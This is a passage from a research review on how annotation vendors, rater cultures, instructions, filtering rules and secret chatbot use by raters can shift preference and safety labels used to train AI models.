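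| Share who would say "unsafe" in both quadrants | Flagged with a score above 0.5 | Flagged with a score above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 22% | 3% |

The stricter threshold removes most false flags but also removes real differences that a small panel cannot demonstrate. With three raters in each of two quadrants, only a split of three votes to none scores above 0.7, and no result scores above 0.9. Small panels therefore explain part of the fall from 10.5% to 3.4%, and neither figure is a good estimate of how many items are sensitive.

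Most items had more than the minimum number of votes. A typical CREHate post has about 15 raters in one quadrant and five in each of two others. If 30% of people in every quadrant would call such a post hateful, the rule flags it 15% of the time by chance. The chance rate averages roughly 5% over the range of posts implied by the team's model for CREHate, so chance could account for nearly half of the 11.1% that the team found.

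Saakyan and colleagues tried different thresholds and excluded quadrants whose raters all had the same gender or age group. They did not report the most useful check, which is to shuffle the raters among the quadrants many times and count how many items the rule still flags.

The evidence from DICES-990 is stronger because each conversation has dozens of raters. Only the Indian raters found 107 of the conversations unsafe, while only the American raters found another 23 unsafe. If the two groups differed only by chance, these numbers would be roughly equal. 7.5% of the conversations still scored above 0.7, the highest rate of any dataset.

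Under this rule, raters' habits in using the scale can also look like judgments of harm. Except in the harm severity survey, the team counted any rating above the lowest point of a scale as "unsafe", so a quadrant whose raters avoid the lowest point will appear to find more items harmful. But the rule misses every item that two quadrants find unsafe and two find safe.

The 10% figure is a share of all items, although the paper's conclusion describes it as the share of unsafe items that a developer could miss. That share can be much larger. An all-American panel would have missed at least 107 of the 223 DICES-990 conversations that most Indian raters called unsafe, or nearly half.

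### Language models as stand-ins for raters

If panels from every culture are too expensive, a developer might use a language model to predict their verdicts. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on the quadrants' majority verdicts, and instructed Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate raters from each quadrant.

On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models did better than always answering "unsafe". They did not do so consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with verdicts from all four quadrants. The models were small, and the two that imitated raters ran at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

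The team then used the fine-tuned models for an easier task, distinguishing culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from those that every quadrant considered safe. Developers could use such a model to decide which items to send to a diverse panel. Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Labeling every comment sensitive would have scored 0.67, so the gains were small, and only Gemma's was statistically significant. Models trained on D3CODE also failed to find sensitive items in the other two datasets. If chance produced some of the "sensitive" labels, no model could learn to predict those labels from the text.

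### Why a group's average says little about one rater

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. That assumption would often be wrong for the raters in D3CODE. Raters in the African-Islamic zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average than raters in the English-speaking zone, but the standard deviation of personal severity within zones was 0.64. If we pick one rater at random from each zone, the one from the African-Islamic zone is harsher only 63% of the time.

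In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual ratings from demographics. They combined five datasets, which together held 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters who had judged the offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety of texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rater's label from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the rater's ID number.

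When the model had been given other labels from the same raters, demographics improved its predictions a little and rater ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For raters whose labels the model had never been given, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that giving the model demographics helped mostly with raters whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared, with no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. The model had apparently used the unique profiles to recognize individuals and had learned little about how people of a certain age or race tend to rate.

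In an earlier paper, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) also found that demographics did not improve predictions beyond what rater identity provided, and attributed this to the ecological fallacy. However, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and that rater identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets or model designs may explain the conflict.

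These findings are compatible with those of Saakyan and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. When the task is to predict one person's label, personal differences matter far more than a gap of 0.30 points between zones. When a developer averages over hundreds of raters from each zone, personal differences largely cancel out and the gap remains. A developer who wants to predict a particular user's preferences should therefore collect that user's own choices, but one who moves a labeling project to another country should still expect the averages to change.

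*Beyond Demographics* also can't show how much region matters, because all its raters were in the United States. A model might learn more from a rater's country than from their age or education, but the five datasets can't be used to test this.

### Disagreement that starts with the task

Some disagreement would arise whoever the raters were, because the task does not determine an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines pairs of responses in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters disagreed. It traces most of the disagreements to underspecified requests or to the style of the responses. For example, if a user asks for "a good dinner for tonight", one response may offer a quick pasta dish and another a slow roast, and raters have to guess which the user wanted. One rater may also prefer a short answer and another a detailed one, even when both are correct.

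This evidence concerns preference labels directly, though not differences between sites, but it suggests how a site effect could arise without a cultural difference. If one contractor tells its raters to favor short answers when a request is vague and another tells them to favor thorough ones, the two sites will disagree on many of the same pairs.

The wording of an item also matters. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 raters scored the harm of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of near-identical requests that they judged equivalent in meaning, and compared the scores from people who had rated both requests in a pair. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

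Two of the pairs show that raters' reactions to wording cancel out in the average only if they go in opposite directions. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in a piece of software. More than a fifth of raters gave the two versions very different scores, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) because the differences went both ways. The other pair asked how to tamper with a nuclear reactor while disabling its safety systems. Its averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so many raters had reacted to the wording in the same way, and adding more raters would not have closed the gap.

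The 16.7% figure is rough because it comes from only three pairs. It also depends on a single researcher's judgment of which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

The same person can rate identical items differently. In PRISM, one participant gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to explain these scores by a stable preference. In a multilevel model, such changes become part of "everything else", together with real reactions that people would repeat if asked again.

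### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's scores varied within random sets of requests. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

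The half of raters with the lower ratios scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering by this ratio reversed the reported 18.6% of majority verdicts.

The 18.6% figure is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the team repeatedly drew panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The total number of requests is not in the appendix. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 requests, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If it is the combined count, filtering out the less consistent raters reversed only about 11% of verdicts. The team also did not report how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the raters, which would reverse some close verdicts too.

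More basically, the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Requests about self-harm include a worried parent asking about warning signs and someone asking for methods. A rater who scores the first at 5 and the second at 95 has high variance within the theme, while one who scores both at 90 has none. The filter may therefore favor raters who react to the topic over those who judge each request on its details. That could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

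The filter could distort data from several sites in the same way. If raters at one site tend to judge by topic and raters at another judge case by case, removing "inconsistent" raters would mostly remove those at the second site. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained reward model.

### Telling different values from different readings of the question

Even a perfectly consistent rater may be answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Tests of measurement invariance look for this by asking several related questions about the same items. Suppose raters at two sites answer questions about whether a response could injure someone, whether it is insulting and whether it is harmful overall. A simple model of the answer to question $m$ at site $g$ is

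$$x_{mg} = \tau_{mg} + \lambda_{mg}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is how much harm the rater sees, $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to it, and $\tau$ is the answer when $\eta$ is zero. An analyst first fits the model with the same $\tau$ and $\lambda$ at both sites, and then lets them differ. If the first version fits about as well, the questions seem to work alike at both sites, and a gap in the answers suggests that raters at one site see more harm. If "harmful overall" needs its own $\tau$ or $\lambda$ at one site, raters there understand or use that question differently.

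Analysis of differential item functioning tests whether groups answer a question differently even when their answers to the other questions are similar overall. ("Item" here means a question, as in psychology.) The method suits DICES-990, whose raters answered 24 questions about each conversation. An analyst could take the cases where a rater said "yes" to exactly five of the other 23 questions, and compare how often Americans and Indians said "yes" to a question about bias. If 60% of the Americans did so but only 30% of the Indians (invented figures), overall strictness could not explain the gap, and there would be reason to suspect that the two groups understood "bias" differently.

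Neither test is conclusive on its own. If raters at one site tend to say "yes" to everything, their answers to all the questions shift together, which looks like a real difference in perceived harm. And a single question may stand out because the groups have different values on that subject. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviews in which raters explain how they understood the question.

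Most preference data records only one choice per comparison, so it can't show why raters disagree. To find out, a developer would have to ask more questions about at least a sample of items. For example, raters comparing responses to the woman whose parents expect her to move home could also say which response gives her something she can act on, and which would be better for her and her family. If raters at different sites agree on both of these questions but split on which response is more "helpful", they probably give the word different meanings, and the developer can define it more precisely. If they split on what would be better for her and her family, a clearer definition of "helpful" will not resolve the disagreement.

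## Comparisons of annotation companies, platforms and instructions

A developer can check whether two contractors label alike by sending both the same items. The most careful published test of this kind comes from surgery, so it applies to preference and safety labels only by analogy.

### The same images at five providers

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had five providers outline the surgical instruments in 234 frames of video from keyhole operations. Four providers were companies whose staff label images full time in an office, and the fifth was MTurk. Each provider labeled every frame four times under each of three sets of instructions, using different raters for each set. This produced 14,040 labeled images from 156 company raters and 708 MTurk workers.

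The frames came with reference outlines, and the team counted a severe error when a rater's outline did not overlap with the reference at all, for example because the rater had missed an instrument. With the shortest instructions, MTurk workers made 549 severe errors, while the median for the companies was 307.

In a model that accounted for the image, the individual rater and the instructions, a company rater's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker (credible interval 0.06 to 0.12). On an image where an MTurk worker had a 50% chance of a severe error, a company rater's chance would be about 8%. The raw counts differ by only 44%, partly because they combine images that almost everyone gets right with images that almost everyone gets wrong, whereas the model compares raters on the same image.

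The three sets of instructions had these effects:

| Instructions | Length | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Baseline |
| Extended text, with counterexamples and unusual cases | 10 slides, 446 words | No significant change |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Odds 0.37 times the baseline |

Professional raters had said in a survey that detailed text would help them, but it didn't. The instructions with pictures also had more text, but the first increase in length had no effect, so the pictures are the more likely cause of the improvement. The providers always received the instructions in the same order, at least ten days apart, so later raters could have learned from colleagues in the same office, but then the second round should have improved too.

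Adding pictures to extended text instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34% at the annotation companies but by only 14% on MTurk. The size of the difference between providers can therefore depend on the instructions.

The companies' advantage over MTurk is harder to explain than the effect of the pictures. MTurk required different software, although all raters were new to the tool they used. Each company rater labeled 72 images and each MTurk worker only four, so the company raters had far more practice. The team did not match raters by country. The annotation company understand.ai sponsored the labels, and Rädsch had worked there. These problems matter less for the comparison of instructions, whose results hold within each provider.

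### Quality checks and cost

Annotation companies often have an experienced employee review and correct labels before delivery, so the client normally sees only the corrected version. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) obtained both versions through a software company that manages annotation projects. With the two longer sets of instructions, review left the median accuracy unchanged at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others. Unreviewed labels from raters who had instructions with pictures were far better than reviewed labels from raters who had minimal instructions.

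The companies also charged less than MTurk for the same images, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what MTurk cost, including review. The more expensive companies did not have more effective reviewers. About 20% of the MTurk images were spam, which the team defined as deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, while the companies delivered no spam. However, the follow-up describes the same number of MTurk workers and the same instructions as the first experiment, so it probably reuses those labels and does not independently confirm the companies' advantage.

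Spam does less damage to a comparison between two responses than to an outline. If 73% of attentive raters prefer response A and a fifth of all labels are random clicks, A still gets 68% of the labels, so random clicking weakens the preference without reversing it.

Review could do more harm to preference labels than it did to outlines, because a reviewer can check an outline against the instrument, but changing a preference replaces the rater's view with the reviewer's. The study had 34 reviewers for 216 company raters, or about one for every six, and the share of images that reviewers changed varied widely between companies. Similar review of preference labels could add a site effect that the client could not detect, because the original labels would be gone.

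### Mechanical Turk, Prolific and trained raters

*Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (Łajewska and Balog, 2023) compared platforms on a text task. Raters read a question and a passage and marked the parts of the passage that answered the question. The raters were regular MTurk workers, MTurk "Masters" (a status Amazon grants for a record of good work), workers on the rival platform Prolific, and three doctoral students trained for the task, who served as experts. Five workers from each of the three crowd groups marked every passage.

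| Raters | Median time per passage | Submissions accepted | Text marked by all five, as a share of text marked by any | Overlap with experts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, regular | 182 seconds | 50% | 2% | 0.36 |
| MTurk, Masters | 63 seconds | 90% | 18% | 0.54 |
| Prolific | 154 seconds | 79% | 14% | 0.50 |

Regular workers and Masters on MTurk differed from each other far more than Masters differed from Prolific workers, so dataset documentation that lists only "MTurk" omits an important detail. The comparison covers just 22 questions on two topics, so the small gap between Masters and Prolific workers could easily be due to the choice of questions. Łajewska and Balog also rejected half of the regular workers' submissions after a manual check, so the overlap in the table probably makes that group look better than it was.

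For the full dataset, they selected 15 MTurk workers with a qualification test, gave them feedback after every batch, and ran a chat channel where the workers discussed difficult cases. On the same 22 questions, the text that all three raters of a passage marked rose to 38% of the text that any of them marked, compared with 25% among the three experts. But the workers' overlap with the experts was 0.54, the same as the untrained Masters had achieved. The training seems to have made the workers more like one another without bringing them closer to the experts. (The experts disagreed so much among themselves that 0.54 may be near the highest score anyone could reach.)

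Trained raters are commonly treated as the standard. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) describes a frequent division of labor in which trained raters create a small reference set and crowd workers label most of the data. A crowd worker who disagrees with the trained raters then counts as wrong. This is reasonable when the task is to find an answer in a passage, but much less reasonable when it is to choose the better of two responses.

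Two groups of annotators can differ in training even when they receive the same instructions, so shared instructions do not isolate the effect of the platform. In *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023), three political science students and a group of MTurk Masters labeled tweets under the same written guidelines, but the researchers had also trained the students.

### Strong and mild preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference

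*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a comparison of vendors in preference data, although it was not designed as one. It presents a public dataset, built by the chip company NVIDIA, with labels for 40,476 pairs of responses. Scale AI managed the raters for three English-language parts, on general requests, science and code. A translation company called Translated managed the raters for the fourth part, in 13 other languages.

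Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with 1 meaning "slightly better", 2 meaning "better", and no zero option. The team then averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result.

In the parts that Scale AI managed, the average preference scores cluster around −2 and 2, so raters usually found one response clearly better. In the part that Translated managed, they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

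An earlier dataset from the same group helps to test the first explanation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same scale, and Scale AI managed all the raters.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Typical preference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Strong | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Strong | 2.06 |
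| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Strong | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Mild | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Mild | 1.72 |

(ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots. The ShareGPT conversations are about a year older.)

Neither the vendor nor the source of the prompts can explain the pattern alone. Scale AI's raters gave mild preferences in HelpSteer2, and the code prompts produced strong preferences even though they came from ShareGPT. Both facts are compatible with no vendor effect. Ordinary requests from ShareGPT may produce mild preferences at any vendor, and code may produce strong ones because it often either works or fails.

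The raters' country does not seem to be the main cause, because the raters for general requests and the raters for code both gave strong preferences, though the two groups were distributed differently across countries. About 85% of the raters for general requests were in the United States, Britain or Canada. About 36% of the raters for code were in those three countries, and many of the others were in India and Egypt.

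The written rules for choosing "slightly better" also changed between the two datasets. HelpSteer2's raters could choose it only if the two responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. HelpSteer3's raters could choose it whenever the responses' helpfulness scores differed by no more than one point out of five. HelpSteer2's rules should therefore have produced stronger preferences than HelpSteer3's, but its preferences were milder.

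A vendor effect is still possible, since Scale AI may have trained its raters differently for the second project. The multilingual part differs from the others in vendor, language, prompts and raters' countries, and no two parts share any items, so the effects of these differences cannot be separated. I think the easier prompts are at least as good an explanation as the vendor.

### Why the strength of labels matters

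The difference can affect training even if its cause is uncertain. The HelpSteer2 paper introduced a version of Bradley–Terry training that multiplies each pair's influence by the strength of the preference, so a pair with a strength of 2 counts as much as two pairs with a strength of 1. The group also used this method for HelpSteer3.

Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of labels, and 70% of raters at the first prefer A while 70% at the second prefer B. If every label counts equally, the result is a tie. If the first site's raters habitually choose "better", with a weight of 2, and the second's choose "slightly better", with a weight of 1, A wins with (2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.30)/3, or about 57% of the weighted total, because of how the raters habitually use the scale.

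Some labels that record a mild preference may be ties. Under both sets of guidelines, raters who considered two responses tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. A label of 1 can therefore mean that the rater slightly preferred the second response, or that the rater saw no difference and chose it because it was shorter. If another project told its raters to break ties in favor of the more detailed response, its labels could differ from these even when the raters at both sites held the same view.

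### How filtering raises reported agreement

The HelpSteer2 paper measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On the raw labels, kappa was 0.489, which is moderate. After the team had processed the data, it was 0.878. The processing had three steps:

1. For each pair of responses, keep the three labels that are closest to one another.
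2. Discard the pair if those three labels span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three labels, round the result, and discard the pair if it is zero. Of the pairs left after step 2, 22% were zeros.

The first two steps raised kappa to 0.843, and the third raised it to 0.878. Some increase is inevitable, because the procedure selects labels for being similar and then measures how similar they are.

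Together, these steps remove every remaining disagreement about which response is better. The scale has no zero, so two labels on opposite sides differ by at least two points. Step 2 keeps such labels only if they are −1 and 1. Three labels that mix −1s and 1s average either −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero, and step 3 discards the pair. The final kappa of 0.878 therefore measures only the retained raters' agreement on how much better the chosen response was.

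The filter can produce a high kappa even from random ratings. If three raters each picked one of the six options at random, their true kappa would be zero, but about 28% of pairs would pass step 2 by chance. The kappa among those pairs would be about 0.8 (0.83 if the distance from −1 to 1 counts as two points, 0.76 if it counts as one). HelpSteer2's raters were certainly not choosing at random, since their raw kappa was well above zero, but the raw kappa is still the one that measures how reliably they made the judgments.

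With five raters, step 2 can never discard a pair. At least three of the five must choose the same response, and three labels on the same side of the scale span at most two points. A small share of discarded pairs is therefore weak evidence that raters agreed.

The filter also treats sites differently depending on how strongly their raters express themselves:

| Raters' labels | What the filter does | Recorded preference |
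|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 1 | Keeps all three | 0, a tie |
| −2, 2, 2 | Discards the pair | None |
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | Drops the two negative labels | 2, apparently unanimous |

In the first two rows, raters are equally divided over which response is better. If raters at one site choose "slightly better" and those at another choose "better", the first site's disagreement is recorded as a tie, while the second's is filtered out. This may explain part of the difference between the Translated and Scale AI data, since a recorded zero always comes from raters who disagreed. The individual labels from before filtering would show how much of the difference it explains.

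The last row could also describe two sites with different values. If the three positive labels come from one site and the two negative labels from another, the filter removes the second site's labels and leaves perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues justify discarding pairs with large disagreements by saying that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. That is sensible for building a clean training set, but it also removes the evidence a developer would need to find a site effect. *Diverging Preferences* suggests that many of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 involve no mistake.

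Kappas after filtering are also hard to compare with one another. For HelpSteer3 they range from 0.894 to 0.897 in the three Scale AI parts and reach 0.857 in the Translated part, which might suggest that Translated's raters were less consistent. But weighted kappa depends on how widely the labels are spread:

$$\kappa_w \approx 1-\frac{D}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is the average squared difference between two raters' labels for the same pair, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of all the labels. The reported kappas and standard deviations give a $D$ of about 0.87 for general requests and 0.83 for the multilingual part. These values are approximate because the published standard deviations describe averaged labels. The retained raters differed by about as much in both parts, and Translated's kappa is lower because its raters used less of the scale.

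The HelpSteer3 paper lists a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2, calculated without ties, next to its own figures, which include them. With ties included, HelpSteer2's kappa would be 0.843, slightly below that of HelpSteer3's multilingual part instead of above it.

### Identical preference pairs at several vendors

Sending the same pairs to both Scale AI and Translated, with the same instructions and software, would be the direct way to settle the question that HelpSteer3 raises. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that did this with any two vendors. One may exist elsewhere, and developers or vendors may have made such comparisons privately.

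A study of this kind would also need to measure how much raters disagree with themselves, as many of the DICES-990 raters did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched existing preference datasets for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and found that the typical rater, not just a few careless ones, was routinely inconsistent.

Two difficulties in the surgical experiments may explain why published comparisons are rare. Rädsch and colleagues used only one dataset, partly because companies that recognized a test might take more care than usual. In the follow-up, a confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the companies they compared.

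## Reports from inside annotation work

Annotation companies rarely let outsiders test their labels, so most public knowledge of the work comes from journalists, unions and the workers themselves. These sources describe how companies hire, pay and check raters, but few of them tested any labels. Their reports mostly show how two sites could label differently, without establishing that they did.

### Where the work goes and how it moves

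Scale AI has organized much of its labeling through a subsidiary called Remotasks. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, counts 240,000 Remotasks workers across Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) confirms that contractors around the world support the company's RLHF work.

Remotasks shut down all its business in Kenya in March 2024, according to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Contrary Research's list of countries therefore seems to describe an earlier workforce. Nobody has published labels from before and after the closure, but losing a site changes the mix of raters, so a project's share of "unsafe" labels could change even if each remaining rater judged the same way as before.

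Annotation work also moves between different kinds of workers. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted engineers from a 6,500-person unit to label data. These engineers probably differ from outside contractors in pay, education and knowledge of the models, so if labels changed after a switch from contractors to engineers, it would be hard to identify the cause.

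Raters may also live far from the users whose conversations they judge. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who found work through the annotation company Mercor. After her first project was cancelled, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing English, and they might not have shared her idea of a suitable tone.

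### Pay, time limits and scoring

Mercor offered Katya the second project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. She had just lost one project without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Other reports describe similar pressure. Perrigo (2025), in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*, writes that many Remotasks workers earn only dollars per day, and that choosing the better of two chatbots' answers is a typical task in the industry. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Scale AI workers describe unpaid qualifying interviews and software that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at the company told the newspaper that the software ensured accurate pay and did not actively monitor workers. The Communications Workers of America's report on data workers in the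 United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems.

These accounts document working conditions, so any effect on labels is an inference. If a company pays $1 per comparison, a rater who spends six minutes reading each one carefully earns $10 an hour, while one who skims each in two minutes earns $30. A rater who skims can still see which response is longer or better formatted, so hurried raters at one site could all favor those responses instead of choosing at random.

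Rules that reward agreement could have a larger effect. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on crowd work, including a survey in which 94% of workers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. The paper also cites a study of image labeling in which workers tended to resolve unclear cases by guessing what the client wanted. A preference label produced this way records what the rater thinks the client prefers.

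Suppose a company scores raters by how often they match their colleagues. At Site 1, 55% of raters privately prefer response A, and at Site 2, 45% do. A rater at Site 1 who prefers B will match a randomly chosen colleague more often if she reports A. If half of the minority at each site learns to do this, the recorded shares for A become 77.5% and 22.5%. The recorded difference between the sites is then 55 percentage points, although the real difference is 10. Agreement within each site also rises, from about 51% to 65%, so the company's quality statistics improve. How often raters conform like this is unknown.

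### False identities and low-effort work

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts a 2025 report by the magazine Inc on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that was supposed to have subject experts train Google's AI systems. Inc drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. The documents describe large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager of a Remotasks work queue told Inc that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients asked for, and that Scale once placed 800 spammers in a single team.

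Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts are consistent with contributors having submitted spam, and they disagree mainly about how well Scale removed it. Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google, so the case is good evidence of weak vetting but not of damaged training data.

Attempts to stop spam can also create a site effect. Some of the memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That would also remove honest raters in those countries, and the data would lose any judgments on which they differ from other raters.

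Such bans also do not guarantee that people in those countries stop rating. Outlier, another Scale AI platform, bases pay on customary wages in each country, so a Canadian account is worth more than a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch posed as an account owner on Facebook and spoke to six people in Kenya about working under borrowed identities. One showed a Canadian account he had used the week before and said the owner gave him half the earnings. Another supplied images with dates and project names from work on an Italian account. A third said that he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

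The investigators saw offers and screenshots but no labels, and people in this market have reasons to exaggerate. One seller took $100 from the investigators for an account and never delivered it. Outlier says that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts when necessary. The investigation shows that a trade in accounts exists, but not what share of Outlier's labels comes from it.

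Borrowed accounts would make differences between regions look smaller than they are. If Kenyans supplied 20% of the labels recorded as Canadian, a true gap of 10 percentage points between the two countries would appear as 8. Borrowed accounts would also undermine checks on agreement, because one person could label the same item from three accounts. The work may still be careful, since the man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended.

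### How often raters use chatbots

Raters can also use a language model to make the judgment for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for this. The practice therefore occurs in commercial model training, but the dismissals don't show how common it is.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, made the largest direct measurement. They asked Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to donate their chat histories and work records. The 408 workers who did so, in the United States, Britain and Canada, had made 712,930 submissions to research studies. The researchers used a language model to identify the submissions in which ChatGPT had supplied or materially helped with an answer. They also surveyed 2,500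 Prolific workers, and did not limit this survey to AI users.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use if a participant admitted it or copied and pasted in a way that suggested it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what they had noticed in crowd workers' written answers.

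| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Prolific workers who reported ever using AI on a study | 11% when asked directly, 14% by an indirect method |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Submissions by those users that involved ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Participants with suspected chatbot use | 8% |
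| Xu and Malkin, MTurk | Participants with suspected chatbot use | 84% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had noticed chatbot use | 44 of 100 |

The 68% and the 1% are compatible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and a single use was enough to count toward the 68%. The self-reports still look too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, at least 43% of all surveyed workers should have reported doing so. Some may have forgotten a single use, or the people who donated their histories may have been unusual.

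Use was also concentrated, with 21 of the 408 workers accounting for 64% of the assisted submissions. Such heavy users have little influence across all of Prolific's studies, but a preference project may depend on a few dozen regular raters, and one heavy user among them could supply a noticeable share of its labels.

In the chat histories, about 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional chatbot detector does not screen. Workers were paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies that visibly banned AI. The 1% figure could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and most of the workers also used other AI services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

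The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be chance, even with about 50 people on each. But the MTurk figure may not come from 49 separate people, because 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, which can indicate coordinated accounts. Xu and Malkin also found that suspected chatbot users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. These differences may not be due to chatbots, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, compared with 8 of the 153 other participants, so the comparison is almost entirely between two platforms. Xu and Malkin point out that careless clicking could also explain the answers.

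Completion speed is a poor way to detect chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in the drone survey, suspected chatbot users took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds against 372), although the difference was not statistically significant.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared raters who labeled quotations unaided with raters who saw suggestions from a language model. Across 410 raters, the suggestions moved the distribution of labels toward the model's own. The result applies to secret chatbot use in preference work only by analogy, because the raters were not choosing between responses, and they saw suggestions supplied by the researchers rather than choosing to consult a chatbot.

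If raters let a chatbot choose, their labels all shift toward the chatbot's preference rather than adding random error. Suppose 40% of people prefer response A, but a popular chatbot always picks it. If the chatbot supplies 1% of a site's labels, A's share rises to 40.6%. If it supplies 84%, A's share rises to 90%, and most of the site's raters appear to prefer A. No one has published a measurement of how many preference labels come from chatbots at any annotation company.

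### Whether shared strain could shift preferences

Strain may change how raters judge, even when they do all the work themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained distress leads raters to favor responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that delay any advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

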